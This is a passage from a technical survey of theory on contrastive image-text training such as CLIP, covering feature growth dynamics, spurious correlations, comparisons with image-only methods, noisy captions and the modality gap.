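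Captions of the same photo can also omit different details, with one describing the dog and another the beach. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue in *SmartCLIP* that this makes it unclear which visual features a model should keep. They propose a modular form of alignment with its own identification guarantees.

The closest evidence on rare details is a test by Cai and colleagues of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on the 400 million pairs in LAION-400M. They counted how often captions mention each of 146 concepts in 15 groups, then collected Flickr photos of each concept and had the model classify them without labelled examples. On average, each colour appears in 2.16% of captions and each photo-editing effect in 0.0118%, which is still about 47,000 captions. F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) were over 65% for groups with coverage above 0.15% and below 40% for severely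 under-captioned groups. A larger model showed the same pattern.

So the model does worse on concepts that captions rarely mention, but it still learns something about them. Rare mention may not be the only reason, because the rare groups are also harder to judge by eye. They include character traits such as "cheater" and "deserving", for which the test had only 17 and 15 photos, found by searching Flickr for those words. Collar colours would make a fairer test, since one could change how often captions mention them without changing the photos.

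## Training dynamics in models with signal and noise features

OpenCLIP does worse on concepts that captions rarely mention, although a perfectly trained model could learn them too. This may be because gradient descent strengthens some features faster than others, and training ends before the slower ones catch up. Proofs about the optimum don't cover this, so some researchers study encoders simple enough to track how the weights change from their random starting values.

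### One coefficient per feature

Suppose every image is a sum of fixed directions $M_1,\dots,M_d$, one for each feature it contains, plus noise. Every caption is a similar sum of its own directions $H_1,\dots,H_d$. Each entry of the embeddings has one weight vector $w$ for images and one weight vector $v$ for texts. Both can be split up by feature:

$$w=\sum_j a_jM_j+\text{noise},\qquad v=\sum_j b_jH_j+\text{noise}$$

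The problem of following thousands of weights then becomes one of following the coefficients $a_j$ and $b_j$. Early in training, when all scores are near zero, the positive pairs dominate, and a gradient step of size $\eta$ is roughly

$$a_j\leftarrow a_j+\eta\,c_j\,b_j,\qquad b_j\leftarrow b_j+\eta\,c_j\,a_j.$$

Here $c_j$ measures how strongly and how often feature $j$ appears in an image and its caption together. Each step multiplies the sum $a_j+b_j$ by $1+\eta c_j$ and the difference $a_j-b_j$ by $1-\eta c_j$, so the two encoders' weights on a feature converge as they grow. Noise in the image has no counterpart in the caption, so its $c_j$ is zero and training does not reinforce it.

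Because the coefficients grow exponentially, a small difference in growth rate leads to a large difference in their size. If $\eta c_j$ is 0.10 for a dog and 0.05 for its collar, 50 steps multiply the dog's coefficient by 117 and the collar's by 11. The later dynamics depend on the negative pairs.

### Two features of unequal strength

Ren and Li (2023), in *On the Importance of Contrastive Loss in Multimodal Learning*, use the data model

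$$x=Az+\text{noise},\qquad t=Bz+\text{noise}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is positive or negative with equal probability and marks one feature as present or absent. The columns of $A$ are perpendicular, as are those of $B$, and column $j$ of each matrix has length $\sigma_j$, the strength of feature $j$. The image noise and text noise are independent. Both encoders are linear, and a rescaling keeps the average squared length of the embeddings at 1.

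The proof divides training into two stages. In the first, the temperature is very high, so the model weights all negatives almost equally. Their effects cancel, and training proceeds as if there were only positive pairs. In the second, the temperature drops to 1 and the negatives take effect.

Ren and Li's equations for the first stage have an exact solution when the encoders are very wide and the data has no noise. With $r$ features, the squared strength of feature $p$ in the embedding is then proportional to $\sigma_p^2e^{\sigma_p^2G}$, where $G$ satisfies $\sum_p e^{\sigma_p^2G}=2r$. The table shows each feature's share of the embedding's average squared length for two features, one twice as strong as the other ($\sigma_1^2=4$ and $\sigma_2^2=1$).

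| | Strong feature | Weak feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| After the positive pairs have aligned the encoders | 89% | 11% | 8.5 |
| After the negative pairs have balanced them | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Positive pairs widen the gap between the features because the strong feature aligns faster and the rescaling keeps their total fixed, so a gain in one reduces the share left for the others. Once the image and text embeddings agree, the positive pairs have no further effect and the imbalance remains.

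Negative pairs make the weak feature grow and the strong one shrink until they are equal. At a temperature of 1, a negative caption that shares the image's strong feature gets about six times the weight of one that doesn't. For the weak feature, the factor is only 1.2. Captions that share the strong feature therefore get 86% of the total weight on negatives, and captions that share the weak one get 55%. Most of the captions that the model still confuses with the true one match it in the strong feature, so the model has to use the weak feature to tell them apart. The density ratio leads to the same balance, since each feature carries one bit of information about the caption, however strong it is.

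Ren and Li prove the general result for many features, with noise and encoders of finite width. They measure imbalance by the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest squared feature strength in the embedding. They assume that the squared strengths in the data differ by at most a small constant times $\log d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. Training with the full loss then brings the condition number close to 1. Training with positive pairs alone still aligns the encoders, but for some choices of strengths the condition number reaches the order of $\sqrt d$.

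The unbalanced embedding can still represent weak features faintly, so Ren and Li can overstate the damage when they describe it as close to rank one, meaning that it represents only the strongest feature. With one strong feature and 999 weak ones, the same equations raise the ratio from 4 to 31. Ren and Li's balance score, which would be 1,000 for equal strengths, falls to 2, but the strong feature still accounts for only 3% of the embedding's average squared length. This imbalance is also much milder than the collapse Chen and colleagues saw when they trained without negatives, because the rescaling prevents linear encoders from mapping every input to one point.

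In simulations, all methods soon picked out positive pairs with nearly 100% accuracy, but only methods that used negative pairs brought the condition number near 1. The two stages also appeared when the temperature was fixed at 1. Ren and Li then trained small networks on top of frozen image and text encoders, using MSCOCO, a dataset of captioned photos with 80 kinds of object. Matching accuracy quickly approached 100%, while balance and zero-shot accuracy rose gradually. This timing fits the theory but does not show that balance caused the gain in zero-shot accuracy, because many things improve as training continues.

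The theory also covers only temperatures of 1 and above, whereas CLIP starts at 0.07. At that temperature the negatives are far from cancelling even early in training, and the two stages may overlap. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) analyses gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) and finds that temperature also influences the offset between image and text embeddings, as do mismatched pairs.

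### Cows on sand

In Ren and Li's analysis, all features are equally useful. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) adds a feature that is useful only during training. Xue and colleagues use an SVD to find the minimiser of Nakada and colleagues' linear loss, rather than following the contrastive model step by step. They then compare that minimiser with the classifier that gradient descent on labelled images approaches.

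Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels. The animal's appearance is the core feature, which is normally distributed with mean $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for camels, and variance 1. The background is the spurious feature, which is close to $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. In the training data, nearly all cows stand on grass and nearly all camels on sand, but in the test data the background is random.

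The score that training produces is a sum of products of image features and text features, weighted by their covariance in the training data. A prompt for "cow" describes the average cow on all backgrounds, so its background feature is 0. The score of an image for this prompt is then about

$$2\,z_{\text{core}}+z_{\text{background}}.$$

The core feature gets a weight of 2 because its covariance with the caption has two equal parts, one from the difference between cows and camels and one from the variation among cows. For a cow on sand, the score is positive if $z_{\text{core}}$ exceeds 0.5, which happens 69% of the time.

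Xue and colleagues attribute the extra weight to what they call intra-class contrasting. Some negative pairs combine an image of one cow with the caption of another, so the model must use what distinguishes the two cows to match each image to its own caption. Supervised classification doesn't require this, because the background cleanly separates almost all the training images, and with more input dimensions than images, the classifier can fit the few exceptions through their noise.

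| Training method | Accuracy on all test images | Accuracy when the background is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | at most 67% | at most 33% |
| Contrasting only different classes | 74% | 50% |
| Contrasting all pairs, with full captions | 81% | 69% |

The best possible accuracy on all test images is about 84%. The middle row of the table shows the supervised contrastive loss, which uses labels to avoid contrasting two images of cows. Its figures come from the formula in Xue and colleagues' appendix, with the normal distribution function at 0 corrected from 0 to 1/2. Because they use 0, Xue and colleagues report an accuracy of at most 50% overall and nearly zero when the background is misleading.

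Intra-class contrasting explains only part of the difference between the supervised and contrastive rows, the rise from 50% to 69%. The rise from 33% to 50% comes from replacing the supervised loss with a linear one, and a classifier built from the two class averages would also achieve it.

### Trees without leaves

In the other mechanism, inter-class feature sharing, the model learns about one class from examples of others. Suppose every photo labelled "tree" has green leaves, but photos of wolves and ski resorts show bare trees in the background. If captions mention those trees, the model can learn that trees need not be green. A supervised classifier is trained only on the labels "wolf" and "ski resort" for those photos, so it gets no training signal to separate trees from the color green.

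In the formal model, there are $m$ pairs of classes. Each class has a core feature of size 1 and a spurious feature of size $\alpha$, which always occurs with it in training. The same features also appear in other classes, independently of each other and weaker by a factor of $\beta$. Up to a common factor, a bare tree's score for the "tree" prompt is

$$1+(m-1)\beta^2-\alpha^2.$$

The term $-\alpha^2$ is the penalty for the missing green, and $(m-1)\beta^2$ comes from trees in other classes. For $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$, supervised accuracy is at most 60%. Contrastive training reaches 100% if there is enough sharing, but for these values the condition requires $m$ to exceed 1,792, or more than 3,584 classes, compared with 1,000 in ImageNet. The theorem thus shows that sharing can remove a spurious correlation, but removing one this strong requires a very large amount of sharing.

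### What the captions must mention

Both mechanisms depend on detailed captions. If captions contain only the word "cow" and no details of the particular cow, the weight of the core feature in the first model falls from 2 to 1, and accuracy with a misleading background falls from 69% to 50%. Describing the exact shade of the grass makes no difference, because it does not change how the core feature relates to the caption.

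In the tree model, accuracy depends on how often captions mention background features. With 4,000 pairs of classes and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, accuracy is 100% when captions mention these features more than about 45% of the time, and at most 50% when they mention them less often. The jump is abrupt because the features in this model take only a few fixed values and there is no noise.

Xue and colleagues tested the effect of captions using handwritten digits. In training, 99.5% of the digits 0 to 4 had a blue background and 99.5% of the digits 5 to 9 had a red one, each in three shades. Test backgrounds were random. The captions were vectors that gave the digit and shade either exactly or only as the category's average. Contrastive training beat supervised training when captions often gave the exact digit, but giving the exact shade hardly mattered, as the theorem predicts.

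They also trained small networks on top of CLIP's frozen encoders, with MSCOCO and with 296,801 images from CC3M, and tested them on six variants of ImageNet. Relative to their accuracy on familiar images, the contrastive models did better on the variants than supervised ones. But their accuracy on familiar images was lower, so their accuracy on the variants was about the same as that of the supervised models. Replacing captions with bare labels made the contrastive models less robust. Removing same-class negatives also reduced robustness, but only when the researchers trained whole models from scratch.

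*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* (2024) reaches the opposite theoretical conclusion, that CLIP's objective cannot offer additional robustness, but finds that larger models and better data do help. Robustness also depends heavily on the data in Xue and colleagues' own model. If all cows looked nearly alike, the core feature would lose its extra weight, and accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds would fall back towards 50%.

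### Encoders with thresholds

Newer proofs cover the training of nonlinear networks. *Contrastive Learning with Data Misalignment* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an image encoder and a text encoder trained together under the spectral loss. Each encoder has one layer of neurons that respond only when their input passes a threshold. In the paper's data model, most captions come from the web, and a caption names the wrong feature with a constant probability below one half.

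Suppose photos of dogs sometimes have captions about leashes, and photos of leashes sometimes have captions about dogs. A neuron's coefficient for "dog" then adds to the growth of its coefficient for "leash", and vice versa. If correct captions contribute a growth rate of 7% per step and mismatched ones 3%, the sum of the two coefficients grows by 10% per step and their difference by 4%. If a neuron starts with a nonzero coefficient only for "dog", its leash coefficient is 27% as large as its dog coefficient after 10 steps and 89% after 50.

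Sun and colleagues prove that training on such captions leaves every neuron with a mixture, and that zero-shot classification then fails with constant probability. Their result requires the probability of a wrong caption to be above the order of $1/\log d$, where $d$ is now the number of features. This requirement makes the result more plausible than the theorem of Cai and colleagues, in which even very rare errors remove a feature.

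The remedy is to train a caption generator on a smaller set of clean pairs and replace an original caption whenever the generated one matches the image better. The probability of a wrong feature then falls to the order of $1/d$, each neuron specialises in one feature, and the zero-shot error approaches zero. In a simulation with 50 features, the remedy worked for nearly all of them when 30% of the original captions were wrong, but it worked less well at 35%.

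Mixed neurons are not harmful in themselves, because applying the same rotation to both embeddings mixes their entries but leaves every score unchanged. The mixing matters if the embedding as a whole hardly separates dogs from leashes, as in the example, where the difference between the coefficients ends up much smaller than their sum.

The evidence from real models is suggestive but indirect. LaCLIP, a version of CLIP that replaces some captions with a language model's rewrites, raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 35.0% to 42.6% with training on CC12M and from 58.3% to 62.3% with training on LAION-400M. However, a measure of how cleanly the classes separate got worse on LAION-400M, and LaCLIP rewrites existing captions rather than generating new ones from the images. Sun and colleagues also found that CLIP classified better when they kept the neurons least similar to the others than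 when they kept a random selection. They interpret low similarity as a sign that a neuron represents a single feature, but dissimilar neurons also duplicate less information, which would help even if each one mixed several features.

How long a feature takes to learn also depends on how common it is. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an attention layer followed by threshold neurons. Both members of a pair pass through the same encoder, so it is not a model of images and text. Features first grow at a rate set by their frequency, then some neurons specialise, and by the end of training a rare feature's coefficient is smaller roughly in proportion to its frequency. If the rarest of $d$ features is half as common as the most common one, the guaranteed share of neurons that specialise in any given feature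 is only of the order of $d^{-4}$, or about one in six million for 50 features.

Their remedy is to temporarily switch off the smallest neurons, which raises the loss on examples with rare features, so those examples have more influence on training. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest, this raised linear-probe accuracy from 74.2% to 81.3%. A similar mechanism could explain OpenCLIP's weakness on rarely mentioned concepts, but the proof would have to cover two encoders and captions that omit features.

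### Features that are not fixed directions

In all these models, the features are fixed directions in the input, and training only changes how much weight each one gets. In photographs, no single direction in pixel space represents "dog", because moving the dog changes which pixels show it. Deep encoders have to build such features layer by layer, and a feature that is hard to build may be learned late even if it is strong and common. The theorems also leave their constants unspecified, so they can predict which of two features grows faster but not when either appears in CLIP's training.

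A sum of features also has no word order, so these models cannot show whether or when an encoder learns to distinguish captions that differ only in word order.

Training can suppress a signal that depends on a combination of features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a supervised two-layer network trained on labels that depend on whether two inputs differ, while a simpler feature correlates with the label. When that correlation is as strong as possible, the simple feature competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it. In the linear example of the dog and the collar, the model learns one feature faster, but the slower one still grows.

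## Image-text training compared with image-only training

In the models described so far, training strengthens a feature when both halves of a pair contain it. SimCLR pairs an image with an altered copy, and Stuart and Wolf treat this image-only contrastive training as a special case of training on two kinds of data, with the altered copy as the second view. The two methods then differ in what the second view keeps from the first. An altered copy of the beach photo keeps the dog, the waves and much of the light, while the caption "a brown dog on the beach" keeps only the dog and the beach.

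The caption is probably the better second view for recognising dogs. It is worse for a task that depends on the waves, because image-text training at its optimum keeps only the factors that the image and caption share (*Toward Structural Multimodal Representations*, 2026).

### One model for both methods

Huang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Comparison between Multi-modal and Single-modal Contrastive Learning*, analyse both methods on the same data. Each image $x$ has a hidden class $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The image, its caption $t$ and its altered copy $\hat x$ each consist of two parts with $d$ entries:

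$$x=(y\mu,\ \xi),\qquad t=(y\tilde\mu,\ \tilde\xi),\qquad \hat x=(y\mu,\ \xi+\epsilon)$$

The vector $\mu$ is the signal, and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ per entry. The caption shares the image's class but has its own signal $\tilde\mu$ and independent noise. The altered copy of the image keeps the same signal and adds a little new noise $\epsilon$ to $\xi$. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is $\|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt d)$, the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise.

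Each encoder is a single layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Image-only training uses one encoder for both views, and image-text training uses two. The score compares the signal parts with each other and the noise parts with each other, so the network does not have to identify which part is signal.

Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent brings the training loss close to zero with either method. They then freeze the image encoder and fit a linear classifier to its embeddings of images with a different signal vector. After image-text training the test error approaches zero, but after image-only training it stays above a fixed constant.

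The image-only encoder fails because it memorises noise. An image and its altered copy have almost the same noise, so the encoder can match them by noise alone, but this doesn't help it classify a new image. In SimCLR, colour histograms were a similar shortcut for matching altered copies of the same image.

### How a caption speeds up the signal

Let $a$ be a neuron's response to the image signal and $b$ the matching neuron's response to the text signal. Early in training, a gradient step is roughly

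$$a\leftarrow a+k\|\mu\|^2\,b,\qquad b\leftarrow b+k\|\tilde\mu\|^2\,a,$$

where $k$ depends on the step size, the temperature and the number of neurons. After a few steps, both responses grow by a factor of $1+k\|\mu\|\|\tilde\mu\|$ per step. In image-only training the second view has the same signal as the first, so the factor is $1+k\|\mu\|^2$. A strong text signal therefore makes the image encoder learn its own signal faster.

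Image-text training on the population loss would ignore image noise and text noise because they are independent. Training here reuses the same $n$ pairs at every step, however, so it can memorise their noise. A neuron in the image encoder can learn to respond to the noise in image 17 and its partner in the text encoder to the noise in caption 17, and each response then reinforces the other. In the proofs of Huang and colleagues, memorised noise grows at about the same rate under image-text and image-only training. Independent noise in the captions therefore gives little protection against memorisation, and the advantage of image-text training comes from its stronger signal.

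Dividing the growth rate of the signal by that of the noise gives

$$R_{\text{image-only}}=\frac{n\|\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2d},\qquad R_{\text{image-text}}=\frac{n\|\mu\|\|\tilde\mu\|}{2\sigma^2d}.$$

If the ratio is above 1, the model learns the signal faster than the noise, and if it is below 1, it learns the noise faster. Whichever it learns faster lowers the loss and shrinks the gradients, so the other never catches up. The theorems cover the case in between, where the model mainly learns noise when trained on images alone but signal when trained with captions. They assume that $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ stays of constant order and that the text signal is at least 2.66 times as strong as the image signal.

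Both ratios grow with $n$, so by this calculation image-only training would also learn the signal with more images. A text signal $C$ times as strong as the image signal reduces the number of images needed by a factor of $C$. This is a much weaker claim than saying that images alone cannot teach the signal.

### The simulation and the coloured digits

Huang and colleagues simulated 100 training examples with $d=2{,}000$, noise of variance 1, an image signal of length 5 and a text signal of length 15. The signal-to-noise ratios are $5/\sqrt{2000}=0.11$ for images and 0.34 for text. Test accuracy came close to 1.0 with image-text training but stayed around 0.5, chance level, with image-only training.

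The growth rates predict this result, because $R$ is 0.63 for image-only training and 1.88 for image-text training. They also predict that the signal starts to dominate at 160 examples without captions and at 53 with them, and the simulation used 100. Repeating the simulation with a few hundred examples would be an easy way to test whether the image-only method catches up.

The settings meet some of the theorems' assumptions, since the text signal is 3 times as strong and $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is 1.25. But the theorems also require $d$ to be at least of order $n^2$, which is 10,000 here. A lemma in the proof requires a far larger dimension, about $4\times10^{15}$ for 100 examples, 50 neurons and a 10% chance of failure, even with the unspecified factors in the size of the starting weights set to 1. The test images are also easier than in the theory, because their signal points in exactly the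 same direction as the training signal. The simulation supports the proposed mechanism, but it was run outside the conditions of the proof.

The other experiment used ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading clue. In the training images, 77.5% of the zeros were red and 77.5% of the ones were green. In the test images, the colours were swapped. A random 10% of labels were replaced, so a model that recognised every digit would score only about 90%.

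| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only (SimCLR) | 88.43% | 12.68% |
| Image-text | 87.77% | 82.13% |

The difference is large, but the "captions" were exact codes for the digit and the colour rather than sentences, because Huang and colleagues assumed an ideal text encoder. These codes gave the image-text method the digit in each image separately from its colour, information that SimCLR did not have. The experiment shows how useful such information is, but it provides little evidence about captions that people write.

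### Reversing the assumptions

The growth rates can be used to estimate what would happen if the main assumptions failed. The estimates in the table still use 100 examples and 2,000 dimensions, and they describe only the early stage of training. Values near 1 are inconclusive.

| Change to the simulation | $R$, image-only | $R$, image-text |
|---|---|---|
| None (image signal 5, text signal 15) | 0.63 | 1.88 |
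| Text signal no stronger than the image's (5 and 5) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Text signal weaker than the image's (8 and 3) | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| Negatives drawn at random, including the same class | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| New, independent noise in the altered copy at every step | no noise to memorise | 1.88 |

Captions bring no advantage when the text and image signals are equally strong, and they hurt when the text signal is weaker. In that case, the image encoder would have learned the signal from images alone, but pairing it with poor captions makes it memorise noise instead. So the theorem proves that a better second view helps, but only assumes that the caption is the better one. The assumption is plausible for object names, because "corgi" is one word in a short caption but a complicated pattern of pixels in a photo. It fails for the photo captioned "our dog" if the task is to tell breeds apart.

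Huang and colleagues also assume that every negative comes from the other class, which requires labels that CLIP doesn't have. If half the negatives share the image's class, they cancel half of the signal's growth, and the class alone can no longer bring the loss close to zero. With 99 random negatives, an encoder that captures only the class has a loss of about 3.9 nats in each direction, compared with 4.6 for one that scores all pairs equally. Reducing the loss further requires memorising individual pairs. Same-class negatives helped in the model of cows and camels, but here all members of a class have the same signal, so contrasting them teaches nothing useful.

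The simulation's alterations are unusually weak. They add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the two versions have a correlation of 0.995. SimCLR uses far stronger alterations and draws new ones at every step. If the alterations replaced all the noise each time, the network would have nothing to memorise, and image-only training would learn the signal however weak it was.

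No simple operation on pixels can remove the beach from a real photo. Distorting the colours, for example, only hides the colour of the sand. But a caption can omit the beach, and this may be a better reason to prefer captions than the one in the theorem.

### Linear encoders and mismatched captions

According to Nakada and colleagues' summary, Yu Huang and coauthors proved in 2021 that, for linear representations, learning from fewer kinds of data can perform worse than learning from all of them, depending on the quality of the hidden representation. The theorem does not involve a contrastive loss, so it cannot be used to compare CLIP with SimCLR.

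Nakada and colleagues make that comparison for linear encoders and their simplified linear loss. An image has $d$ entries and is a linear mixture of $r$ shared factors plus noise, and so is its caption. The encoder's error is the distance between the directions it has learned and the directions of the shared factors. To make an image-only pair, they assign each entry of an image at random to one of two copies and blank it out in the other. With noise spread over all $d$ directions, and up to constants and some logarithmic factors, the bounds on the error are:

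| Method | Error that remains with unlimited data | Error from $n$ examples |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only, with random masking | $r^{3/2}\log d\,/\,d$ | $\sqrt{rd/n}$ |
| Image-text, with a share $\eta$ of correct pairs | none | $\frac1\eta\sqrt{rd/n}$ |

Masking causes the permanent error because no entry appears in both copies. Training therefore uses information about how different entries vary together but not about how much each entry varies, so it loses part of the signal.

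The permanent error in the image-only bound is tiny for real image sizes. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries. With ten shared factors, the permanent error is about 0.0025, while the error that shrinks with more images is still 0.061 at 400 million images. The two become equal only at about 240 billion images. If half the captions belong to other photos, the image-text error doubles to 0.12, so the image-only bound is lower. These figures are upper bounds without their constants, so they cannot establish which method is better.

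*Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* proves that the factor $1/\eta$ is unavoidable for this loss. When half the pairs are mismatched, training needs four times as many pairs to reach the same error. As $\eta$ approaches zero, the captions become useless, but the shared factors can still be recovered from the images alone because, in this model, images vary most in those directions.

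That paper's remedy is to train once on all pairs, discard the pairs that the first model scores low, and train again on the rest. This improves the error's dependence on $\eta$ from $1/\eta$ to $1/\sqrt\eta$ when most pairs are correct, and removes the dependence when few are.

Nakada and colleagues tested mismatches by pairing handwritten digits with photos of clothes, so that, for example, every 2 was linked to every pullover. They used 500 images of each kind in ten classes. They then switched each link on or off with some probability and measured how often a piece of clothing was matched to a digit of the right class.

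| Probability of switching a link | Share of correct pairs | Accuracy | Accuracy after removing suspect links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 68.4% | 67.5% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 62.8% | 67.2% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 15.9% | 66.2% |

The second column follows from the set-up, in which each image has 50 correct partners and 450 wrong ones. Training still worked when most pairs were wrong, though it eventually broke down. Nakada and colleagues removed suspect links by grouping images with similar partners into ten clusters and dropping the links between clusters. This restored nearly all the accuracy, but real captions don't divide so neatly into ten groups.

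Both linear models assume that anything in the image but not in the text is unstructured noise, so they leave out a likely advantage of captions. Suppose photos differ strongly in lighting, which brightens or darkens all pixels together. Two halves of a masked photo share the same lighting, so image-only training learns it as if it were content. Captions rarely mention lighting, so it hardly affects the covariance between image and text.

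### Captions as links between photos

Zhang and colleagues prove that image-text training with the spectral loss has the same best image embeddings, up to rotation and scaling, as training with a particular image-only loss. Each positive pair in the image-only loss consists of two photos drawn independently from those that go with the same caption.

The proof uses the normalised co-occurrence matrix $\tilde P$. The image embeddings depend on its left singular vectors, which are also the eigenvectors of $\tilde P\tilde P^\top$. The entry of that matrix for two photos $x$ and $x'$ is

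$$\frac{\sum_t p(t)\,p(x\mid t)\,p(x'\mid t)}{\sqrt{p(x)\,p(x')}},$$

and the numerator is the probability of drawing this pair of photos through a shared caption. In the two-photo world, two photos linked in this way show the same animal 68% of the time. The singular value that separates dogs from cats falls from 0.6 to $0.6^2=0.36$, because a wrong caption can occur at either end of the link.

An altered copy nearly always shows the same animal as the original, so by this measure SimCLR's pairs are cleaner. But they never connect two different dogs. The caption "funny dog" connects photos of different animals in different poses, and the bound of Zhang and colleagues improves when photos of a class are better connected. They model this with a random graph in which photos with similar details are linked with a high probability and photos that share only a general concept with a lower one.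 At a fixed labelling error, a smaller gap between the two probabilities gives a better bound. (The last sentence of the published theorem names the wrong graph as the better one, but the inequality before it points this way.)

Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP and SimCLR with the same type of network on YFCC15M, a set of 15 million Flickr photos with text, and examined the embeddings of 1,000 ImageNet photos from ten classes. They estimated a labelling error of 0.601 for CLIP and 0.846 for SimCLR, and a connectivity within classes of 1.322 for CLIP and 1.072 for SimCLR. However, they estimated both quantities from the trained embeddings, not from the training pairs. SimCLR's labelling error is close to 0.9, the rate at which two photos chosen at random from ten equally common classes differ in class, so it cannot be how often cropping and recolouring change what a photo shows. The figures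 confirm that CLIP's embeddings separate classes better, but they don't explain why.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test by adding caption-like links to SimCLR. They used OpenAI's trained CLIP model to find each photo's nearest neighbour in the batch and treated the two as a positive pair. After 100 epochs on ImageNet, linear-probe accuracy rose from 61.2% to 67.4%. Using CLIP to drop doubtful positive pairs or unhelpful negatives raised accuracy by at most 1.1 points. These results fit the idea that captions contribute links between different photos. But the neighbours came from a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and a strong image-only model might have found equally good ones.

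### Training both ways on the same images

Public CLIP models have usually seen far more images than image-only models, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of more data. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the difference in data by training both kinds of model on the same 10 million web images. Its image-only method was DINO, in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on other views of the image. The table gives linear-probe accuracies.

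| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photos for the same classes) | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |

Captions made no difference on general categories but improved results on cars by 20 points. This could be because many captions include the car's model name, which links photos of that model in different colours and places. Results on flowers do not fit this pattern. Captions also did not improve robustness on ImageNetV2, in contrast to the 69-point gap on coloured digits, but new photos of the same classes are a much milder test than swapped colours.

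Liu and colleagues also connected each encoder to a language model and asked it questions about images. The CLIP version scored 47.5% and the DINO version 40.0% on questions that require reading text in the image. The two scored nearly the same on other kinds of questions.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, made a similar comparison with 2 billion images and networks of 1 to 7 billion parameters, using DINOv2, a later version of DINO. In question answering, CLIP stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters, while the image-only models continued to improve and overtook it on average from 5 billion. CLIP's remaining lead was in reading text and charts, and that depended heavily on which images the other model had seen. These are the scores for networks with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 2 billion examples, with repeats where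 the set was smaller:

| Method and training images | All questions | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| DINOv2, all images | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| DINOv2, only images containing text (50.3%) | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| DINOv2, only charts, tables and documents (1.3%) | 53.7 | 40.4 |

An image-only model can therefore learn to read charts better than CLIP if it is trained on enough of them. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) finds that such models also learn something about what written words mean. These results count against any theory in which captions are necessary for such features. They are compatible with the idea that captions reduce the amount of data needed, although Fan and colleagues did not test that mechanism. Most of their runs used each image only once, so the models had little chance to memorise noise. Their images also came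 from a collection assembled for training CLIP, so text may have influenced which images the image-only models were trained on.

*Text-Conditional JEPA for Learning Semantically Rich Visual Representations* (2026) found that captions help less as networks grow. It adds captions as an input to I-JEPA, a method that predicts the embeddings of hidden parts of an image. On the same ImageNet photos, linear-probe accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.6% for a large network and from 79.3% to 80.4% for a larger one. Neither method is contrastive, and neither are DINO and DINOv2. A closer test of the theories would train CLIP and SimCLR on the same images at several dataset sizes and vary how clearly the captions name the classes.

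Image-only models lack zero-shot classification, but Fan and colleagues point out that one can add it afterwards by training a text encoder to match the finished image encoder. Zero-shot classification therefore requires captions at some stage, but perhaps not for training the image encoder.

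## Tests of the theories on trained CLIP models

Several of the identifiability proofs depend on an optimal model giving each image the same embedding as its caption. Trained CLIP models do not come close to this. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 captioned photos from MSCOCO with CLIP and found the images and texts in two separate regions of the sphere, a separation they called the modality gap. The average image embedding was 0.82 away from the average text embedding, so the average cosine between an image and its own caption can be at most 0.66, while perfect alignment would make it 1.

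### Why the loss permits a gap

The density-ratio result allows image and text embeddings to lie in separate regions. It determines the scores only up to a constant, and an offset between the two kinds of embedding can change just that constant. In the two-photo world, the best embeddings were +1 and −1, at a temperature of 1.443. We can shrink them to +0.8 and −0.8 and add a second entry, 0.6 for both photos and −0.6 for both captions, which keeps all lengths at 1. Matching pairs then score 0.28 and mismatched pairs score −1. At a temperature of 0.923, the loss is −0.193, the same minimum as before, but the average photo and average caption embeddings are 1.2 apart. If the second entry were +0.6 for the captions too, the loss would be the same and there would be no gap.

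The gap therefore counts against theories that predict perfect alignment, but not against the claim that CLIP learns the density ratio. A theory still has to explain why training ends with a gap even though the loss can be just as low without one.

### Starting position and temperature

Liang and colleagues gave two reasons for the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. First, the two encoders start with their embeddings in different places. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone (two photos passed through a random ResNet have an average cosine similarity of 0.99), and networks with different random weights have different cones. Second, the contrastive loss can preserve the gap. When they moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other at its final temperature of 0.01, the loss went up. This increase disappeared at higher temperatures, and also in a small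 simulation once they removed the pairs that the model matched wrongly.

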